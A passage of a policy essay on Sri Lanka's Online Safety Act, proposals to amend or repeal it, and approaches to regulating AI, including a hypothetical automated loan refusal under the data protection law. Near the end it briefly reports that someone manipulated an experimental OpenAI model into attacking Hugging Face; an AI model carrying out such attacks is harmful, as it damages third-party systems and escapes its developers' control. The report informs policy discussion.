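Six cases are enough to show that the magistrates' route is slow, as predicted in the 2023 talks. They are weaker evidence of who would use the Act if all of it were working. Going to court takes money and confidence, and the cheaper route, a complaint to the commission, was never available. Women might have used that route. The talks give good reasons to think it would also have been too slow for them, but this has not been tested.

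### What Samarajiva would put in its place

The present government asked for comments on the Act in August 2025. According to a summary by LIRNEasia (2025), Samarajiva drafted the organisation's submission, in which it said the Act's framers had failed to understand how content spreads virally, criticised several offences as vague and asked for the Act to be aligned more closely with existing laws.

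Natesan's primer, published a month earlier, shows how much of the Act duplicates other laws. A 2024 statute on contempt of court already applies to the internet. The Penal Code's wording on cheating doesn't depend on any technology, so it covers cheating online too. She also finds parts of the Act too broad or too narrow. The Act defines a bot as a program for running an automated task, which could include a customer service chatbot. Its section on child abuse only refers back to the Penal Code and does not deal with deepfakes.

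She advised defining "false statement" more precisely in section 12. Samarajiva and Ranasinghe would delete the section, because they consider its terms "irremediably vague" and the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that vagueness violates the constitution.

They differ in the same way over the commission. Under the original bill, the president would have appointed all five members without a recommendation from the Constitutional Council, which vets senior public appointments, as Counterpoint reported from one of the petitions. The Act requires the council's approval. Natesan worried that people could read this as a formality after the fact, and proposed that the president appoint members on the council's recommendation. Samarajiva and Ranasinghe think five people outside the judiciary should not decide what is true, however they are appointed. A better appointment process would make the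 commission fairer, but it would not reduce the delays.

They want to replace it with a small unit inside either the national computer emergency team, SL-CERT, or the telecom commission that Samarajiva once ran. The unit would screen complaints and send the serious ones to the platforms through a fast "green channel". The platforms would then use their own software to find and remove the copies, which a government notice could not do. They expect orders from a commission to slow the process, because companies would send everything to their lawyers first.

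By Samarajiva's own reasoning, fast takedown can endanger lawful speech, because a true report about a candidate, like a lie, has most of its effect within a few days. A platform that removes the report just before an election and restores it two weeks later has effectively censored it. Platforms also have little to lose by deleting a Sri Lankan post when an official body asks them to. Samarajiva warned in 2023 about excessive "private regulation" by platforms, and the 2025 article proposes a right to appeal arbitrary takedowns to the courts or a review body.

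That is a necessary safeguard, but an appeal comes after the removal and may well be decided only once the story is no longer news. The article doesn't specify which complaints the unit should refuse, or whether it would publish its requests. It also matters that the unit would sit within the telecom commission, which a ministry official chairs. It would be safer to limit the green channel to intimate images, child abuse and fraud, where a trained officer can usually judge a complaint quickly, and to exclude political falsehoods. Ranasinghe has since argued for better civil remedies for defamation, including faster injunctions, according to LIRNEasia's *Online Safety* page. Those would suit cases of damaged reputation better than a criminal law does.

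The plan also depends on the companies cooperating voluntarily. Samarajiva had argued in the context of data protection that global firms have little reason to obey a small market's rules, and they may also have little reason to staff a special channel for one. He and Ranasinghe offer no figures from countries that have tried such a channel. Still, screening complaints locally would save the platforms work, which makes them more likely to cooperate than the threat of prosecution would.

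The Asia Internet Coalition, whose members include Apple, Google, Meta and X, called the Online Safety Bill "unworkable" and said it would hurt foreign investment, according to The News International's *Sri Lanka passes tough social media law*. The MP Harsha de Silva had criticized the bill in similar terms in September 2023, and Counterpoint's *Online Safety Bill may drive away tech giants from Sri Lanka* (2023) inferred from his criticism that the firms might leave. It is hard to know how serious that risk was. Companies have every reason to exaggerate it while a bill is before parliament, and these companies never had to decide whether to leave because there was no commission to send them notices.

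### Amendment or repeal

Others wanted the whole Act repealed. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, asked for repeal and a new drafting process in *GNI Recommendations on the Online Safety Act and the Need for Repeal* (2025). The next day, the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers, sent the review committee its *Observations, Comments, and Recommendations on the Online Safety Act, 2024* (2025). According to Daily FT's *ICJ urges Govt. to scrap Online Safety Act*, it objected to the commission's broad powers, the weak judicial oversight, the severe punishments and the Act's effect on transgender people. The researcher Sanjana Hattotuwa also believes that amending the Act cannot fix it.

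Samarajiva's position is closer to theirs than the word "amendment" suggests. Without section 12, the commission and its procedure, and the offences that duplicate older laws, little remains except the sections on private information and child abuse. Parliament could put both in a short new law or in the Penal Code. The practical argument for amendment is that victims would keep some protection in the meantime, but judging by the record of six cases, they have had very little.

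Successive governments have preferred to amend the Act rather than repeal it. Six months after it passed, the previous government published the *Online Safety (Amendment) Bill* (Sri Lanka Gazette, 2024), which proposed to drop two of the vaguer offences. After the National People's Power (NPP) came to power, Sri Lanka Brief accused it of going back on an election promise to abolish the Act, in *NPP govt decides to keep the Online Safety Act with amendments* (2025). But the manifesto, as Samarajiva and Ranasinghe quote it, promised only to amend the Act by removing restrictions on free expression.

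In May 2025 the Cabinet decided to appoint a review committee headed by a Supreme Court judge, according to Daily FT's *Govt. to amend Online Safety Act* (2025). But the solicitor general chaired the committee that took comments that autumn, and the members the minister listed were officials, including a senior police officer. In January 2026 deputy minister Kaushalya Ariyarathne told a newspaper that the review was almost complete, Sri Lanka Brief (2026) reported. She wanted the new version to do more about gender-based harassment and hate speech, so it may add offences as well as remove them.

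An opposition MP, Ravi Karunanayake, presented a private member's bill to repeal the Act, Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Online Safety (Repeal) Bill* (2025). It passed its second reading on 23 June 2026 and went to a standing committee, according to Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Business of the House for June 23, 2026*. Both steps were probably a formality, as Zira Daily had listed them together for the end of the day's business. Three days later President Anura Kumara Dissanayake told Parliament that the government would not enforce the Act in its existing form and was preparing a revised version, according to Citizen News' *President Announces Plans to Revise Online Safety Act*.

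The Act remained law as of those June statements, which are the latest firm news of its future. The president can decline to appoint a commission, but section 24 still lets an aggrieved person go straight to a magistrate. All six cases that Samarajiva and Ranasinghe counted began that way.

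## Regulating AI in Sri Lanka and its neighbours

Samarajiva has written at length about telephones, personal data and online speech, but he doesn't seem to have published a full position on regulating AI. Most of LIRNEasia's advice on the subject comes from his colleagues, chiefly Merl Chandana, who leads its data and algorithms team. Samarajiva may not agree with all of it, because he has criticised one of the legal rights that Chandana relies on most.

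### Samarajiva on AI

In December 2024 LIRNEasia held a forum in Colombo on finding data for AI. "We've been working on AI since 2012," Samarajiva said when he opened it, according to the Daily Mirror's *LIRNEasia hosts Exclusive Forum in Colombo*. He was using the term broadly to include the machine learning that researchers applied to large datasets long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

He also chaired a panel on electricity and asked it to discuss the hypothesis that poorer households often own less efficient appliances and so pay more. Daily FT's *Data, AI, and Sri Lanka's future* (2024) reported Chandana's reply that LIRNEasia had interviewed over 4,000 households and found this to be true. Neither newspaper quotes Samarajiva on regulation.

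He was more sceptical in February 2026, when he wrote about the government's plan to make Sri Lanka a regional hub for data centres, buildings of computers that run AI and other online services. In Daily FT's *Why data centres?* (2026), he complained of the "hype overdrive" at that month's AI summit in Delhi and asked what taxpayers would get for the Rs. 500 million (US$1.6 million) the plan would cost in 2026. In Viet Nam, which is also trying to become a hub, building a data centre costs an average of US$6.9 million per megawatt, so Sri Lanka's allocation would pay for less than a quarter of a megawatt at that price.

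Private investors would therefore have to supply nearly all the money, and Samarajiva doubted that the country would gain much for its land, electricity and water. One of Bangladesh's data centres created only 69 jobs. A hub also needs foreign customers, and he noted that governments such as Malaysia's are paying for their own AI clouds. Eranga Weeraratne, the deputy minister of digital economy, told The Morning that the water requirement was "very manageable", but agreed that electricity tariffs and grid reliability needed a lot of work.

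Samarajiva also warned that quantum or biological computing might make today's data centres obsolete. This warning is more speculative than the rest of his case, and he doesn't need it, because the costs and the few jobs are reason enough for doubt. The column is about public spending and does not discuss what rules should apply to companies that build or use AI.

In September 2026 Samarajiva wrote about the personal data that the state holds. Critics of Sri Lanka's digital identity scheme had pointed out that attackers in the anti-Tamil pogrom of July 1983 used electoral registers to find their victims. Samarajiva replied that those registers were photocopies, according to LIRNEasia's *In the Media*. He thinks the danger comes from the amount of personal data the state holds, digital or not, which insiders can misuse and outsiders can copy. Any AI system that a ministry builds on such records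 would have the same problem, though this is an inference from his argument and he is not known to have said it.

### Chandana's case for soft law

Chandana told Munasinghe (2025), in *Implementation is the crucial next step for AI governance*, that people are wrong to treat the risks of AI as distant. Sri Lankan organisations already use AI in health care, shops, transport and finance, and the government's new digital services will produce much more data for it.

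He nevertheless opposes a comprehensive AI statute for now. The technology changes too fast for lawmakers to keep up, and he thinks Sri Lanka lacks the regulatory capacity to enforce such a law. He would begin with soft law, meaning non-binding guidelines, standards and codes. Regulators would also apply existing statutes to AI and learn where the gaps are as they did so.

"Soft law" is a slightly misleading name for this plan, because much of its force would come from binding law. The Constitution guarantees equality, and the PDPA requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. The Consumer Affairs Authority could treat unexplained price differences set by an algorithm as an unfair trade practice. Officials could interpret the Right to Information Act, or Parliament could amend it, so that ministries must disclose their use of AI. The soft part would include a public register of government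 AI systems, as in the UK, and independent audits with published summaries. Chandana also likes Singapore's "sandboxes", in which companies test new systems under government supervision.

He offers two options for oversight. The government could extend the remit of an existing regulator or create an advisory council inside a body such as GovTech, the state's digital agency. He warns against overloading agencies that are still learning their main job, and the data protection authority is one of them. A council could start sooner because it needs no statute, but it could not issue binding orders. Chandana wants the people who coordinate AI policy to have enough time for it, because committees of busy volunteers tend to achieve little.

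Helani Galpaya, LIRNEasia's chief executive, has focused more on government. At a meeting of public auditors in the Maldives in August 2026, she described a poor worker who learns that the "machine" has refused a welfare application and gets no chance of human review (Ameresekere, 2026, *LIRNEasia CEO Helani Galpaya at the SIDS SAIs Symposium in the Maldives*). She also noted that guidelines define "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" differently, and suggested asking what exactly they should protect. A government could deal with the welfare problem quickly, without waiting for a new Act, by ordering its departments to have an official check every automated refusal.

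Two other colleagues focus on data governance. Muhammad Aslam Hayat, a senior policy fellow, argued in January 2026 that Pakistan needs better data rules more than it needs more data, because its current rules are fragmented and favour state control over citizens' rights. In March, according to LIRNEasia's *AI regulation Archives*, he added that trustworthy AI depends on data governance as well as on algorithms and computing power. Ashwini Natesan, the lawyer who proposed amendments to the Online Safety Act, makes a similar case for Sri Lanka in Daily FT's *AI ambitions need a strong Data Governance foundation*. She would decide what data will power AI systems, and who governs it, before considering algorithms and uses. Starting with data suits software that scores or profiles people, but it helps less with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because the fault may have little to do with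 anyone's personal data.

### An automated loan refusal

Lending is a good test of how far existing law can go. In a speech published by the Central Bank of Sri Lanka (2025), the bank's governor said AI was streamlining banks' work on loan applications. He also warned of algorithmic bias, according to The Morning's *CBSL Governor urges responsible AI adoption in banking* (2025).

Suppose that in February 2027 a seamstress in Batticaloa applies for a small loan through a licensed finance company's app. The software rejects her application within seconds, and she suspects that it gives a lower score to everyone from her district.

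The obvious law for the applicant to try is section 18 of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022*, which gives people a right to a review of decisions made by software alone. The lender would probably argue that its refusal does not have the "irreversible" impact that the section requires, because she can apply to another lender. Originally, she would also have had to show that the decision affected a right under some written law. The *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025* extended this to rights under the Constitution, which include equality. That helps someone who alleges discrimination, although it is less clear how far constitutional rights bind a private lender.

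The exceptions are a bigger obstacle. Section 18 gives no right of review if the person consented to the automated decision, or if it was necessary for entering into a contract, such as a loan. The seamstress could argue that automation wasn't necessary, since a loan officer could have decided, but the app may well have asked for her consent on its first screen. The company would then have to follow only the safeguards that the data protection authority sets in its rules.

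Chandana says the Act makes the use of AI in credit "a matter of legal accountability". That seems too optimistic unless the authority writes strong rules. The same exceptions weaken Samarajiva's 2021 complaint that the right of review would burden companies, because a company could often avoid such reviews by getting consent.

If the right did apply, the company would have a month to answer, or up to three months if it gave reasons for the delay. The seamstress could appeal to the authority and then to the Court of Appeal. But she could not do any of this in February 2027, because section 18 is in Part II, which the Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Order under subsection (3) of Section 1* (2026) leaves out of the January start. The penalties will not be in force either, as the law firm Neelakandan's *Data Protection in Transition* (2026) explains. The Data Protection Authority says in *Application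 of PDPA in the Public Sector* (2026) that it will hear appeals only once the relevant provisions are in operation. From January the company must at least use accurate data and assess the risks before it profiles people, but it won't face a fine under the Act if it does neither.

She would get more help from the Central Bank of Sri Lanka, whose *Financial Consumer Protection Regulations* (2023) forbid lenders to discriminate on grounds irrelevant to the service, such as race, caste, gender or religion. Officials can demand a lender's records, and the Central Bank's board can order the lender to stop a practice, change a product's terms or compensate customers. The Central Bank must also provide a way to settle disputes out of court. These powers are stronger than anything the PDPA will offer her in February, but Chandana's interview does not mention the Central Bank.

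Some gaps would remain. The company might say that her district is relevant because it helps predict who will repay. But district can also stand in for ethnicity, and she cannot see how the software weighs it. She would have to persuade the Central Bank to investigate, and its staff would need the skills to test the software. The regulations apply only to firms the bank regulates, so they would not cover an unlicensed lending app. If a clerk glanced at the score and pressed "refuse", the decision might no longer count as solely automated, in which case section 18 would not apply even after Part II takes effect.

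The Right to Information Act and the Constitution would be more useful to Galpaya's welfare applicant, who is dealing with a ministry, than to someone dealing with a private company. But there is probably no specialist regulator for welfare decisions with powers like the Central Bank's.

### South Asia's strategies and Europe's delay

*AI Governance in South Asia* (Mohanty, February 2026) found that India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan all had a national AI strategy, at least in draft, but none had a separate AI law or any immediate plan for one. Mohanty calls this approach pragmatic. Chandana reviewed a draft of the paper, so it isn't fully independent support for his own view. The absence of AI laws is also weak evidence that soft law works, because a government that had never considered the matter wouldn't have one either.

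The five countries differ in how softly they regulate AI. India published governance guidelines in November 2025, has an AI safety institute, and lets agencies such as its central bank write guidance for their own industries. But according to the guidelines, there are gaps in liability and copyright, and targeted amendments to the law may be necessary. The government has also proposed binding rules that would require certain platforms to detect and label synthetic content. Bangladesh's draft policy would put high-risk systems under strict oversight.

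Sri Lanka's draft strategy, *AI Sri Lanka 2028*, proposes soft law as an interim measure and a comprehensive, risk-based regulatory framework in the longer term. It would set up a national AI centre to write guidelines and coordinate agencies, and an advisory council on responsible AI. The strategy was still unapproved when Mohanty wrote. Two months earlier, Chandana had said that making it official should be the government's first priority, because only then could the state start moving budgets and setting up bodies to carry it out. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sri Lanka Reaffirms Commitment to Responsible AI* (2026) reports that President Dissanayake restated the country's commitment to responsible AI at the Delhi summit, but a speech does not enable the state to start that work.

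Chandana's main foreign evidence against a comprehensive law is the European Union's AI Act. The EU had to revise its plans when generative AI arrived, and it has had trouble implementing the Act since. A delay announced after that interview strengthens his argument. The Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring, and most of them were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Sri Lanka has fewer officials and less money than the EU, so it could hardly expect to do better.

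The delay is weaker evidence that the EU was wrong to legislate. Companies still know roughly what they will have to do and by when, which they may not under a voluntary guideline. Governments also postpone laws because businesses lobby against them, and a delay for that reason would be little evidence of whether a regulator could cope. The PDPA is also an awkward comparison for Chandana, because it is itself a comprehensive law on a European model and has been delayed for longer than the EU's high-risk rules.

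### Whether to act now

Chowdhury and Das (April 2026) accept that unenforceable laws fail, but they oppose waiting to regulate. They want one well-funded regulator and a focus on a few priority sectors. In February 2026, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also called for proactive regulation.

Chandana is closer to these critics than the phrase "soft law" implies. He wants the government to start now and rejects the idea that regulation necessarily stops innovation. He argues that consumers are more willing to use a product if they know that safeguards exist. He fears expensive audits for low-risk uses and confusing rules that hurt small firms most. A law confined to a few sectors could avoid most of these problems.

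The main disagreement is over who should regulate AI. A single AI regulator would have engineers who could examine a lender's software, and people would know where to complain. But it would have to learn banking, medicine and welfare, and it would compete with existing agencies for the same few experts. The journalist Fernando (2026) reported in *PDPA enforcement to begin within a year from Jan. 2027* that the data protection authority was still recruiting in May 2026, four years after Parliament passed the PDPA. A second new agency might well take as long to staff.

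In the loan case, it would be quicker to give the Central Bank a small team that can test scoring software. But Chowdhury and Das are right about priorities. Preparing guidance for every industry at once would leave very few experts for each, and it makes sense to begin where a wrong decision does the most harm to people who cannot easily challenge it, as in welfare.

Another weakness in the case for building capacity first is that officials learn much of what they need by handling real complaints, which they can't do until the provisions on complaints are in force. Chandana's own plan depends on this kind of learning, since he expects regulators to find gaps in the law as they apply it. Bringing Part II of the PDPA into force, even for large lenders only, would probably teach the authority more than another year of training courses.

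### The most advanced models

LIRNEasia mostly advises on data, fairness and public services, but it has also discussed more severe risks. In August 2026 Chandana gave a television interview on the "wonders and dangers" of AI. According to LIRNEasia, the interview covered a recent incident in which someone manipulated an experimental OpenAI model into carrying out several attacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The published summary does not include his recommendations.

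The following month LIRNEasia published *Sri Lanka at WAIC 2026* (Sudusinghe, 2026), which compares two speeches from that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for laws and ethical principles that keep AI "safe, secure and controllable". Weeraratne, speaking for Sri Lanka, said that countries in the Global South should help write the rules from the outset. He added that global safety regulations would mean little unless developing countries received the technical capacity to implement them.

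Weeraratne's request is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which dangers the regulations should cover. The domestic laws that Chandana would use can't meet it either. Chandana acknowledges that the PDPA does not regulate AI models, and a guideline for Sri Lankan banks or hospitals will not change how a company in California or Beijing tests a model before releasing it. Sri Lanka would still have to deal with the consequences if someone used such a model to attack its banks or power grid, so it has good reason to train people to respond even while larger countries argue over the rules.
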